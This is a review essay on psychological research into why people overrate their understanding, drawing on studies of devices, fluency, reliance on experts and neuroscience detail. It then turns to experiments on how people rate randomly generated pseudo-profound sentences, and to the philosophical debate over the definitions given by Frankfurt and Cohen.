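The evidence that people overrate their understanding does not depend on the exact size of the drop in their ratings. Different research groups have found a drop with devices, natural phenomena and policies, and when Meyers and colleagues included people who explained nothing, their ratings fell less than those of people who gave explanations. In Rebecca Lawson's bicycle experiment, people's mistakes were also clear without reference to their self-ratings.

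How far people overrate themselves is much less certain. In an earlier sample of 51 people, Wilson and Marsh found that self-ratings fell by 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener and 0.83 for a car's ignition system, but did not fall significantly for one of the five devices. Meyers and colleagues measured falls of 0.11 to 0.20 standard deviations for explained items, before subtracting any fall among people who only copied a text. The estimate varies with the device, the wording of the question and the other items on the list.

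The drop can also understate people's overconfidence when they do not notice their mistakes, as with Lawson's bicycles, or overstate it when they lose confidence in things they can explain well. A more direct measure would compare people's first ratings with someone else's grades of their explanations, though the graders would need the same training on the scale as the participants to make the two comparable. Likewise, anyone who tests a judge of AI arguments by asking the judge to explain an argument back should grade the explanation, because the judge may lose confidence for reasons unrelated to that argument.

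## Why people feel they understand more than they do

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people overestimate their understanding. People may mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works, think about it too abstractly to notice the gaps in their understanding, confuse familiarity with knowledge, or count other people's knowledge as their own. More than one of these reasons can apply at once.

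These accounts mostly concern what people believe they know before anyone explains anything to them. Someone judging an argument, however, has just read another person's explanation. Its technical detail or appeal to everyday experience can make them feel they understand, even when the explanation is wrong.

### Knowing what a thing does

Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, use this example to show that the same phrase can refer to two kinds of knowledge. Functional understanding is knowing what a thing does and how to use it. Mechanistic understanding is knowing how its parts produce the result. When people rate how well they understand a stapler, they may answer the easier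 question, about function, and so overrate their understanding of the mechanism.

Zemla and Corral had 329 students rate how well they understood how 41 devices work, on a 7-point scale. Half the students saw a picture of each whole device. The others saw its parts, such as a car with its hood up or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 with the whole device and 4.22 with the parts. Ratings were higher with the whole device for 40 of the 41 devices. The exception was a spray bottle, for which the two groups' ratings were nearly the same.

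The pictures of parts may have reminded students that the question was about mechanism, or they may only have shown students parts they didn't recognise. A second experiment, with 381 students, used no pictures. Alongside each rating, some students judged whether a statement about an unrelated mechanism was true, for example that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged statements about function, for example that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time, and a third group judged no statements. The average ratings were 4.84 with the mechanism statements, 5.10 with the function statements and 5.11 with none. Since the function statements made no difference, people may think of function by default.

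The gap of about a quarter of a point is much smaller than the 1.15-point gap in the first experiment. Unfamiliar parts may therefore explain much of the earlier result, although the statements may also have been a weaker reminder of mechanism than the pictures. The mechanism statements were also harder, and struggling with them may have made students feel less knowledgeable in general. Zemla and Corral reply that the devices most affected in one experiment tended to be the most affected in the other, which a general loss of confidence would not explain, but the correlation was only 0.32.

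Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave higher first ratings to devices with a larger share of visible parts. This seemed to contradict the idea that seeing the parts lowers people's ratings by making them think about mechanism. But devices with mostly visible parts, like bicycles, also tend to have fewer parts than devices that hide them, like televisions, so people may have rated them higher because they are simpler. Zemla and Corral avoided this problem by comparing ratings of the same device with and without its parts in view.

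Rozenblit and Keil had a different explanation, that people mistake what they could work out by looking at an object for something they already know. Rebecca Lawson's bicycle experiment fits this well, since people who could look at a bicycle made few errors. The two explanations are compatible, since people are used to seeing a can opener's gears but not the inside of a stapler.

The results for tides and rainbows show that confusing function with mechanism cannot account for the whole illusion. Rozenblit and Keil found a slightly larger illusion for devices than for natural phenomena, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion plays a small part. Their participants also saw an example of a mechanistic explanation before rating anything, so they had less reason to misread the question than Zemla and Corral's students did.

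### Thinking about a thing in the abstract

In 2010, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla proposed that people overrate their understanding because they think about things too abstractly. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* explains that, on this account, an abstract idea of an object has less detail and so is likely to hide the gaps in a person's knowledge. For example, a toilet can be described abstractly as a device that empties its bowl and refills its tank, and nothing seems to be missing. Someone who thinks about the parts will soon run into questions, such as why pouring in a cup of water leaves the level in the bowl unchanged when releasing a whole tank of water empties it. This explanation could apply to tides as easily as to toilets, unlike the explanation that people confuse function with mechanism.

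In one experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, some people rated how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, while others rated how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. The second wording produced lower ratings and a smaller illusion. But that wording both makes people think about a pen concretely and makes clear that the question is about mechanism, so the result supports both explanations.

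In another experiment, participants explained either why or how they do everyday things, such as getting dressed or backing up a computer, before they rated anything. The exercise was meant to change how they were thinking, since people tend to think abstractly about why they do something and concretely about how they do it. It changed the size of the illusion but had no effect on participants' first ratings.

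This fits the theory poorly, because abstract thinking should inflate the first rating in particular. If the groups' first ratings were the same but later fell by different amounts, the groups must have differed in how they rated themselves after explaining. Perhaps describing everyday actions step by step helped people write better explanations. Zemla and Corral suggest that the exercise may not have made people think about mechanisms, since getting dressed is a procedure rather than a mechanism. They also suggest that the training on the rating scale may already have shown everyone what kind of understanding the researchers meant.

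*The Flatland Fallacy* (Jolly and Chang, 2018) suggests that when people think they understand something in the abstract, they may have only a mental placeholder for a detailed explanation, such as the idea of a hidden mechanism. They feel certain because the placeholder is there. "Gravity" could be a placeholder for someone who cannot say why there are two high tides a day. The idea is plausible, but Jolly and Chang offer it as part of an argument about why psychologists favour simple theories, and they do not test it.

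### Ease and familiarity

Americans have seen a great many pennies, but when Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams showed people fifteen drawings of a penny, only one of them accurate, fewer than half picked the right one. Zemla and Corral cite this experiment as evidence that our memories of very familiar objects lack detail. A familiar object is easy to recognise and think about. Psychologists call this ease fluency and suspect that people often take it as a sign of knowledge.

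*Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* (Jordan, Zajac and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that changed how easy something was to process without adding useful information. People thought a recipe would be easier to follow when it was in a more readable font. Students reported understanding a paragraph about the science of climate change better when it came with a photograph of a flooded street. The photograph shows a possible effect of climate change but not how carbon dioxide traps heat. Jordan and colleagues suggest that such a picture helps related thoughts come to mind, and that readers mistake this for understanding.

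They then tested how far the effect could go. Participants imagined having to land a small plane whose pilot was incapacitated. Some watched a silent video, just under four minutes long, of pilots landing a plane. The camera was behind the pilots, so viewers could not see what their hands were doing. A retired airline pilot who had trained other pilots called the video "100% useless" as instruction.

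In the first experiment, with 198 people, those who had watched the video rated their confidence that they could land a plane without dying at 38 out of 100 on average, compared with 29 for those who had not. Viewers' average confidence that they could land as well as a pilot was 25, compared with 16 for the others. An experienced pilot put the real chance of surviving at 10% to 15%. The viewers were no less aware than the others that landing a plane takes great expertise.

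In the second experiment, with 582 people, the effect depended on the order of the questions. When people first rated their chance of landing without dying, the video again raised their confidence by about ten points. When they first compared themselves with a pilot, their average confidence was 29.6 with the video and 29.0 without it. Comparing themselves with an expert may have reminded people of what they could not do. Jordan and colleagues had not planned to compare the two orders, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a single question can remove the false confidence.

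It is also unclear whether ease of imagining the landing caused the confidence. People who had watched the video did not find it easier to imagine landing the plane than people who had not. Ease of imagining it was more strongly linked to confidence among viewers than among non-viewers. That is consistent with fluency, but confident people may find success easier to imagine. No group watched an unrelated video for comparison. The experiments also measured confidence in a skill rather than the feeling that one could explain how a plane lands.

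Finding a text easy to read can be a fair sign of understanding it. A mechanic finds a description of a gearbox easy to read because they know about gearboxes. The feeling of ease becomes unreliable when something else has made the description easier, such as a larger font or a photograph.

### What other people know

The philosopher Hilary Putnam knew that elms and beeches are different trees, but admitted that he could not tell them apart. He could still use both words correctly because other people know the difference. The four experiments in *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* found that children and adults overestimate how well they know what words mean, because they underestimate how much they rely on outside sources to settle exactly what a word refers to. The effect was stronger in young children.

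Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether people make a similar mistake about explanations. In the experiments they report in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), participants read about natural phenomena that the researchers had invented, including a glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. None of the descriptions explained the phenomenon, but some said that scientists understood it and others that scientists did not yet. Participants rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon. The ratings were generally low, and Brown University (2016), where Sloman worked, described the effect as small but consistent.

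The effect disappeared when scientists understood the phenomenon but kept their explanation secret. People therefore seem to count knowledge as partly their own when they could get access to it. If they had instead reasoned that a phenomenon scientists can explain must be less mysterious, and so easier for them to understand too, secrecy would not have removed the effect. Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that the same idea may apply to search engines and chatbots.

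Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the effect in China as well. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, found it again among 291 Americans who read about humming stalactites and rocks that melt in water. Participants were more likely to report having received an explanation when they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon. Jones and Haga see this as evidence that readers did not mistake the news item itself for an explanation, because they would have done so in both conditions. But the difference may also be a weakness, because only one version stated that scientists had thoroughly explained the phenomenon, and some readers may have treated that statement as an explanation.

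In their second experiment, 396 people read about a court hearing in which a psychologist assessed a defendant's state of mind with an invented technique called Cognitive Intent Imaging. People rated their own understanding of the technique at 2.07 on a 5-point scale when the psychologist understood the science behind it and could explain it, compared with 1.52 when the psychologist did not. They also gave the testimony more weight in the first case, 47 out of 100 instead of 32. Whether the psychologist had one year of experience or more than fifteen made no significant difference.

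It is reasonable to trust an expert more when they understand their own method, but the participants were wrong to feel that they understood it better themselves, since they had learned nothing more about how it works. Someone judging a case who thinks they understand a method may see no need to check, whereas someone who trusts an expert knows that they are relying on another person.

Relying on other people's knowledge is normal even among scientists. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) points out that most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become an image, and depend on colleagues who know more. This works well as long as people remember where their own knowledge ends and choose trustworthy experts.

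### Technical detail that explains nothing

People who know a fact often overestimate how many others know it. One explanation is that they find it hard to set aside their own knowledge and imagine someone else's point of view. Another explanation, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, is circular because it only restates the finding. In 2008, Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and circular explanations like these for findings in psychology. Some versions also mentioned the brain areas involved, which added nothing to the reasoning.

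People without training in neuroscience and students taking a cognitive neuroscience course found circular explanations more satisfying when the explanations mentioned the brain, but experts did not. The references to the brain seem to have made it harder for non-experts to notice that the explanations were empty. Keil describes people in such cases as having false "rushes" of insight, although they understand no more than before.

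Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same preference in 2015, in four experiments with 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience made both good and circular explanations seem better, more than irrelevant detail from other sciences did. Adding brain images to the text had no further effect. Robert Michael and colleagues similarly found that a brain image does little or nothing to make people believe a conclusion, after combining the original study with ten new experiments on nearly 2,000 people. The technical wording therefore seems to matter more than the picture.

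Pictures may still affect how well people feel they have understood something. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which people rated their understanding of a finding about the brain higher when they saw images of brain activity than when they saw the same information in a bar graph. These results do not contradict each other, because believing a conclusion is different from feeling that one has understood it. The experiments on neuroscience wording do not directly measure this feeling, because participants rated how good or satisfying an explanation was. A reader can be satisfied with an explanation without believing that they could repeat it.

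Irrelevant detail can also reduce what people learn. In another experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, students attended a lecture about how lightning forms. Some also heard interesting but irrelevant facts, such as how many Americans lightning kills each year, and later recalled less about how it forms. Such facts can draw listeners' attention away from the mechanism.

### Learning a wrong explanation

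People can also be sure they have understood a text when they have missed something important in it. Keil cites experiments in which students who thought they had understood a passage had overlooked outright contradictions. Researchers call this the illusion of knowing. According to *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring*, it typically appears when people judge their learning immediately after studying, while the material is still in working memory. They can easily mistake remembering a sentence they just read for understanding it.

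People usually discover the illusion of explanatory depth when they try to explain something and cannot. Someone who has read a bad explanation may not discover it this way, because they can repeat every step even if the steps are false. An experiment on physics videos shows how this can happen.

For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two short videos about force for students training to be primary-school teachers, most of whom had studied little physics. The correct video explained that a force makes an object accelerate, and that an object can keep moving at a steady speed with no force acting on it. The false one presented force as something that a moving object stores and uses up. Both used the same speaker, drawings and example, a golf ball that rolls to a stop. The correct video attributed the stop to friction,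 while the false one said the ball ran out of force.

The false account, that moving objects stop because their stored force runs out, fits what people see every day, since a bicycle slows down when the rider stops pedalling. It fails where there is almost no friction. If it were true, a space probe with its engines off would gradually stop, but a probe can coast for decades.

| | Correct video (80 students) | False video (69 students) |
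|---|---|---|
| Correct answers chosen, before and after | 45%, 63% | 48%, 50% |
| Answers based on the misconceptions, before and after | 33%, 35% | 34%, 65% |
| Belief in having understood, from 1 (strongest) to 5 | 1.71 | 1.66 |

The students who watched the false video were just as convinced that they had understood as those who watched the correct one. They were more convinced by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but this difference was not statistically significant. The students would have had almost no way to tell which video was correct from this feeling alone. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the false video to produce a stronger sense of understanding because it matched everyday experience, but the results did not support this.

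The test scores also show that learning the right account did not remove students' misconceptions. After watching the correct video, students chose more of the right answers, but about as many answers based on the misconceptions as before. They could choose both kinds because each question had two correct answers and two based on the misconceptions. As Keil notes, people can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, as long as nothing makes them compare the two.

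The experiment has some limits. The questions closely followed what the two videos had taught, so each group could be expected to learn the content of its own video. The measure of belief combined students' opinions of the video with their opinions of their own understanding, and the two may not have varied together. Students may also have trusted the videos more because their university showed them, though this would have affected both groups. Both videos covered the same topic, one on which intuition is known to mislead people. A false explanation that conflicts with everyday experience might be less convincing.

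This result is more worrying for people who judge arguments than the usual finding that people overestimate how well they understand zippers. They may explain an argument back fluently and without doubt because the argument has supplied the words. The students' mistakes appeared only when they answered questions about particular situations, and the researchers could detect them only because they knew the right answers.

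### What a writer can change

Suppose a writer explains that a refrigerator keeps food cold by moving heat from the inside to the outside. This is true, but it describes the function and leaves out the mechanism. The writer could add that engineers have understood the process for more than a century, that many models use a refrigerant called R-600a, and that the refrigerator removes heat much as a pump removes water from a boat. A photograph of a compressor might make the passage seem even more complete. But the reader would be no closer to knowing how heat can move from a cold box to a warmer kitchen.

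To explain that, the writer has to describe what happens to the refrigerant. It takes up heat as it evaporates in tubes inside the refrigerator. The compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the kitchen, so it gives off its heat through tubes on the outside and becomes liquid again. A narrow tube lowers its pressure before it returns to the inside. A reader who has followed this can work out that leaving the door open will warm a closed kitchen rather than cool it, because the heat comes back out into the same room, along with heat from the electricity that runs the compressor.

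A writer can control most of the cues that make readers feel they understand, though not how familiar they already are with an object such as a refrigerator. The writer can make the wording smoother, choose comparisons from everyday life, add pictures and technical terms, mention that experts understand the subject, and describe only what a thing does, so that readers never think about how it works. Vague wording may also seem profound. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and some, such as a good comparison or a clear diagram, can also help people understand. But all of them can be added to a wrong explanation as easily as to a right one.

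## Pseudo-profound statements and how receptivity to them is measured

The students who watched the false physics video came away believing that a moving ball uses up a stored force, and a question about a space probe could reveal their mistake. Some sentences give a reader no belief definite enough to test. For example, a computer program produced "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" by stringing impressive words together at random. Nothing follows from this sentence, so believing it would not lead anyone to get a question wrong. Yet when psychologists ask people how profound such sentences are, most people rate them as at least somewhat profound.

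### An empty sentence and its neighbours

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) began the experimental study of pseudo-profound statements, which give an impression of meaning but have no meaning that a reader can discern. One of its examples is "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The grammar suggests that someone wrote the sentence to communicate something. Shuffling the words into "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract" removes the grammar and leaves word salad.

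Lies and errors have a meaning. A seller who says that a car has never been in an accident may be lying or mistaken, but the buyer understands the claim and can ask a mechanic to look for repairs. A difficult sentence also has a meaning, although some readers need help to find it. "The derivative of a constant function is zero" is opaque to anyone who has not studied calculus, but a teacher can explain that a quantity that never changes has a rate of change of zero. A metaphor such as "Friends are the salt of life" is literally false, but we can express recognisably the same thought by saying that friends improve life as salt improves food.

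A difficult sentence and a meaningless one can look alike to a reader who doesn't understand them. The reader has to decide whether the sentence is meaningless or they just don't know enough to understand it.

### Frankfurt's definition and Cohen's

The psychologists took their term from philosophy. Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, remarks that most people are confident they can recognise bullshit, which is perhaps why few have studied it. He defines it by the speaker's indifference to truth. Liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to tell the truth, but a liar hides that he wants us to believe something he thinks is false, while a bullshitter hides that he does not care whether what he says is true. For example, a student who has not read a novel might write in an exam that it explores the tension between freedom and duty. Even if this happens to be true, it is bullshit by Frankfurt's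 definition.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, argues that Frankfurt described only one kind of bullshit. Cohen defines another kind, found in academic writing, by the text rather than the writer's state of mind. The text is unclear and nobody can clarify it, because any clear version would be unrecognisable as a version of the original. An honest writer can produce such a text without realising it, and an honest reader can believe and repeat it. Cohen quotes a sentence about dialectic and class struggle by Étienne Balibar, whom he considers an honest thinker. He says the sentence sounds good when read quickly, and that the remedy is to read it more slowly.

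Cohen declines to define clarity, but he offers a test that he credits to Arthur J. Brown. If adding or removing a "not" leaves a sentence just as plausible, the reader has not grasped any claim in it. "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena" sounds about as deep as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." By contrast, removing the "not" from "A wet person does not fear the rain" loses its point, that someone who has already suffered a harm has little reason to dread it.

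The test has to be used with some care because its result depends on the reader. Someone who knows no calculus would find it as plausible that the derivative of a constant is not zero as that it is zero. If a sentence fails the test with this reader, the reader has not understood it. The sentence is at fault only if it also fails with better-informed readers. Cohen also says that some unclarifiable texts would pass the test.

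In a reply to Cohen, summarised by the British magazine Prospect, Frankfurt asked what counts as clear if Cohen will not define it, and how anyone could establish that a text is unclear by its very nature. A text that at first seems absurd may be original and complex. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to dismiss a demanding philosopher, but a less serious one for anyone judging a sentence that a program assembled at random, because the sentence has no author whose thought a scholar might recover.

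Psychologists who study these sentences usually cite Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, because a program that picks words at random has no concern for truth. The philosopher Jonathan Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity*, accepts that the sentences fit this definition but thinks it is the wrong one for this research, because a sentence's origin cannot explain how people respond to it if they do not know that origin. They would read the same words if a sincere mystic had written them. Jonathan Wilson therefore prefers Cohen's definition, under which the experiments test whether people find depth in statements that nobody can make clear. Cohen's definition also avoids an awkwardness in Frankfurt's, which involves hiding one's indifference to truth, something a program cannot do.

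Not every randomly generated sentence meets Cohen's definition. One of the statements Pennycook and colleagues used was "Your consciousness gives rise to a jumble of neural networks." Most neuroscientists would reply that this reverses cause and effect, and they could not say so if the sentence had no meaning.

### The guru effect

Readers usually treat obscure writing as bad writing, but they make exceptions for some authors. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) argues that readers too often judge writing they do not understand to be profound, and he explains this by the way people trust and interpret one another. A reader who cannot follow a passage may conclude either that it is faulty or that the thought is too deep for them, and they are more likely to conclude the second if they trust the author. Pennycook and colleagues note that vagueness can strengthen this impression by suggesting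 that the meaning is too important to put plainly.

Sperber argues that the effect can run out of control as it spreads through a population. For instance, a newcomer who hears that clever people admire an author may take their confusion as a further sign of the author's depth. They then express admiration too, which gives the next newcomer one more reason to do the same.

Writers can fool themselves in a similar way. Cohen quotes the philosopher Michael Otsuka on academics who try to be profound and end up obscure. They can see that their work is not profound when they write clearly, but if nobody can make their writing clear, it is hard to show that it isn't profound, so they can go on thinking it is.

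The guru effect differs from the illusion of explanatory depth in that people who admire an obscure author may know they don't understand him, whereas people who overrate their understanding of a zipper think they understand it. A person might therefore call a sentence profound because it seems to express a deep truth they have grasped, or because it seems too deep for them to understand. Jonathan Wilson uses research on the illusion of explanatory depth to explain receptivity to pseudo-profound sentences. His explanation fits the first case best, because that reader feels able to say what the sentence means but has never had to try.

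### Building the scale

Pennycook and colleagues built the Bullshit Receptivity scale (BSR) from ten sentences that two websites generated automatically. One site randomly combines words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a best-selling author on spirituality and health. The other uses a list of profound-sounding words that its creator compiled. Typical items are "Imagination is inside exponential space time events" and "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity."

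Participants read that the researchers were interested in "how people experience the profound" and that the statements came from "relevant websites". They had to think for a moment about what each statement might mean and then rate how profound it was, with "profound" defined as having deep meaning and great, broadly inclusive significance. The scale ran from 1 (not at all profound) through 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly) and 4 (definitely) to 5 (very profound). A person's BSR score is the average of their ratings.

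In the first study, 279 students at the University of Waterloo gave the ten sentences an average rating of 2.6, and each sentence averaged above 2. Only 18.3% of the students had an average below 2, while 27.2% had an average above 3. Students who rated one sentence highly tended to rate the others highly too, which suggests that the score reflects a general tendency rather than a liking for one or two sentences.

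The average rating of 2.6 falls between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, so it does not mean that the typical student found the sentences deeply meaningful. Only one of the scale's five options is for a sentence with no depth. Inattention could also have raised the scores, because random ratings would average about 3, and 35% of the students failed a check on whether they had read the instructions. But the results were similar without those students.

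The second study added ten of Chopra's real tweets, such as "Nature is a self-regulating ecosystem of awareness." Pennycook and colleagues deliberately picked vague ones, so they do not represent his writing as a whole. Participants did not learn who had written them. The tweets received an average rating of 2.77, compared with 2.46 for the random sentences, and people's ratings of the two were strongly correlated (0.88). Whatever leads people to find depth in random sentences seems also to apply to at least some sentences that a person wrote and published.

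Two further studies included sentences with a real meaning. Some were motivational quotations, such as "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence". Others were mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

| Study | People | Pseudo-profound statements | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 students | 2.6 | – | – |
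| 2 | 187 online participants | 2.46 (Chopra's tweets: 2.77) | – | – |
| 3 | 114 online participants | 2.72 (half of them Chopra's tweets) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 online participants | 2.29 | 3.13 | – |

In the third study, people rated the quotations only a third of a point more profound than the pseudo-profound statements. The gap grew to 0.84 points in the fourth study, where all the pseudo-profound statements were random. The tweets probably account for some of this difference, since people in the second study had rated them higher than the random sentences. The mundane statements may also account for some of it, because a vague sentence may look deeper next to a mundane one than next to a good quotation. One reason for the fourth study was to see what happened without the mundane statements.

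### Readiness to find meaning, and failure to notice its absence

Pennycook and colleagues propose two mechanisms that could lead someone to rate an empty sentence as profound. One is a general readiness to accept what one reads as true or meaningful. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following the philosopher Spinoza, holds that people have to believe a statement to understand it, and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people whose attention was overloaded came to believe information that the researchers had marked as false. The experiment used statements with clear meanings, however, so it does not show that people also initially accept sentences with no meaning.

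The psychologist Bertram Forer showed how readily people accept vague statements in a classic demonstration. In 1949 he gave each of his students what appeared to be a personal character sketch based on a questionnaire. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken their 13 statements from an astrology book. Every student accepted at least eight of them. Statements like "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you" do have a meaning. The students' mistake was to think the descriptions applied to them in particular.

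The other mechanism is a failure to notice that a sentence is empty. A reader who could see this on examination might mistake the sentence's vagueness for depth and so never examine it. Unlike general readiness, this failure should affect empty sentences more than meaningful ones.

In signal detection theory, readiness to find meaning corresponds to the criterion, and the ability to notice its absence corresponds to discriminability. A BSR score alone cannot separate the two, so the researchers added the quotations. Someone who finds depth everywhere will rate both kinds of sentence highly, whereas someone who cannot detect emptiness will rate them about the same. Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating of the pseudo-profound statements from their average rating of the quotations, and called the difference bullshit sensitivity.

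Suppose one reader rates the quotations 4 on average and the pseudo-profound statements 3.5, while another rates them 2 and 1.5. Their BSR scores are 3.5 and 1.5, but both have a sensitivity of 0.5. A third reader, who rates them 4 and 1.5, has the same low BSR score as the second but a sensitivity of 2.5. The second reader may just give low ratings in general, whereas the third clearly distinguishes between the two kinds of sentence.

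There is good evidence that some people readily find meaning in statements. People who rated the pseudo-profound statements higher also tended to rate the quotations higher (the correlation was 0.38 in the third study and 0.43 in the fourth). In the third study, almost half the participants gave every mundane statement the lowest rating, but 22 of the 114 gave these statements unusually high ratings. Those 22 also found more depth in the pseudo-profound statements than the other participants did.

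The evidence on detection is weaker. On average, participants rated the quotations higher than the pseudo-profound statements, so people distinguish the two to some extent. If some people detect emptiness by thinking harder, those who reason well should have higher sensitivity scores. They did in the third study, but the relationship was not significant in the full sample of the fourth.

The subtraction is also only a rough measure of how well people tell the two kinds of statement apart. The quotations use plain language and the pseudo-profound statements use lofty words, so the score partly reflects which style a person prefers. Someone who finds motivational quotations trite will have a low sensitivity score even if they recognise every random sentence as empty. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of items should match more closely. A stricter comparison would use sentences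 that have the same lofty vocabulary but a meaning their writers could explain.

### Can a random sentence mean something?

In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me* (2016), Craig Dalton objected that the researchers had assumed the sentences were empty because a computer had generated them. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting and asked who had said it. After learning that it came from a computer, she still enjoyed thinking about it.

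Dalton also offers a Buddhist interpretation, in which "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He compares the sentence to the riddles of Zen Buddhism, which can lead to insight without making literal sense, and to the music that John Cage composed partly by chance. If a sentence changes how someone sees the world, Dalton argues, it does not matter whether a sage or a computer produced it. He would judge a sentence by what happens in a reader's mind over minutes or even months of contemplation. He still found no depth in a random sentence about gaining access to "the quantum soup itself".

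In *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) reply that they had expected people to find meaning in the sentences and had set out to measure this. Following Frankfurt, they define bullshit by how someone produces it, not by how others interpret it, so a reader's interpretation cannot change whether a sentence is bullshit. They add that Dalton's point would undermine their method only if people were as likely to find meaning in random sentences as in real quotations, but people had rated the quotations higher.

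They also argue that if finding meaning in these sentences takes skill, as Dalton's view implies, more reflective people should rate them higher. But the more reflective participants rated them lower, even for the five random sentences that people had found most profound. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective readers may be able to find a meaning but realise that they have supplied it themselves.

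The reply settles how the researchers use the word "bullshit", but it does not quite answer Dalton's question of whether the sentences can be worth thinking about. Cohen's definition answers the objection more directly. Dalton's interpretation depends on a Buddhist sense of "phenomena" that he brought to the sentence. A physicist might take the same words to mean that random fluctuations cancel out in a large enough system. The two interpretations have almost nothing in common, and nothing in the sentence favors either, so neither is a clearer version of it.

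However, Cohen does not want to condemn good poetry, which can also be impossible to clarify, so he calls a text bullshit only if it also fails to suggest anything worth thinking about. If Dalton and his friend gained something from the sentence, it may escape Cohen's definition, at least for readers like them. But a sentence that prompts a good thought has not expressed that thought. Testing whether such readers have understood anything would require asking about the thought they arrived at, such as what they now expect to happen when they meditate.

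Dalton's objection also raises a practical problem, since some random sentences are easier to interpret than others. In the second study by Pennycook and colleagues, the average profundity ratings for the twenty random sentences ranged from 2.16 to 2.87. One of the two highest-rated sentences was "As you self-actualize, you will enter into infinite empathy that transcends understanding", which a generous reader could take to mean that people become more compassionate as they mature. But "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth" was rated just as high and is much harder to paraphrase, so ease of interpretation cannot fully explain the ratings.

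With only ten sentences, a few unusual ones could affect the results. In *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023) therefore used sixty and treated them statistically as a random sample of all the sentences the generator could produce. This let them estimate how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between the sentences.

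### What the instructions invite

Another objection is that the instructions could reasonably lead a cooperative participant to conclude that the statements had some depth and that their job was to say how much. Participants read that the study was about the profound and that they should think about what each statement might mean. They were not told that a statement might have no meaning. Pennycook and colleagues concede that people may naturally assume that statements in a psychology study are meant to convey something. They defend the lack of a warning by arguing that people seldom get one in everyday life.

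The philosopher Neil Levy gives a reason to take this objection seriously in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*. Readers understand a difficult text partly by being charitable, which means assuming that the author has something sensible to say and looking for it. A text that a charitable reader finds tolerably clear may be incomprehensible to an uncharitable one. Levy argues that it is rational to decide how charitable to be from the context, including who wrote the text and where it appeared. On this view, participants who trusted the researchers were following a sensible habit that misled them in this setting.

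The instructions could explain why the ratings were fairly high overall, but not why people rated "Newborn babies require constant attention" so much lower, and the quotations higher, under the same instructions. They may also explain some of the differences between people, since some participants may trust researchers more than others. Researchers could test this directly by warning half the participants that a computer had generated some of the sentences, then comparing the two groups' average ratings and sensitivity scores. If the warning lowered the ratings of random sentences and quotations equally, it would have made people more sceptical without helping them tell the two apart.

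### Who said it, and where it appears

If readers interpret a statement more charitably when they admire its source, an empty sentence should seem deeper when it is attributed to an admired person. Gligorić and Vilotijević tested this in two experiments for *Who said it?* (2020). People rated pseudo-profound statements and meaningful quotations on their own, under the name of a famous author, or as part of a short story. In the first experiment, everyone saw all three contexts and might have guessed what the researchers were comparing. In the second, each person saw only one. Overall, context such as a famous name made the pseudo-profound statements seem more profound, but its effect on the quotations was inconsistent.

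*Hidden wisdom or pseudo-profound bullshit?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports two experiments with 571 people in total. Participants read statements attributed either to admired people, such as the Dalai Lama, or to less admired ones, such as Kim Kardashian. They searched harder for meaning in pseudo-profound statements when the speaker was admired. The speaker made no such difference for mundane or motivational statements, perhaps because their meaning was already plain. Participants also found statements from admired speakers more profound. Searching for meaning is sensible when a statement has one, but any meaning readers find in a random sentence is one they supplied themselves.

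A pseudo-profound phrase can make something else seem deeper. Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, showed students abstract pictures, some with randomly generated titles such as *The Deaf Echo* and others with no title. In their second and third experiments, some pictures had mundane titles such as *Canvas 8*. The students rated each picture's profundity from 1 to 5.

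| Pictures | Students | Pseudo-profound title | Mundane title | No title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, first experiment | 200 | 2.60 | – | 2.31 |
| Computer-generated, second experiment | 218 | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Computer-generated, third experiment | 200 | 2.34 | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| By artists, third experiment | 200 | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

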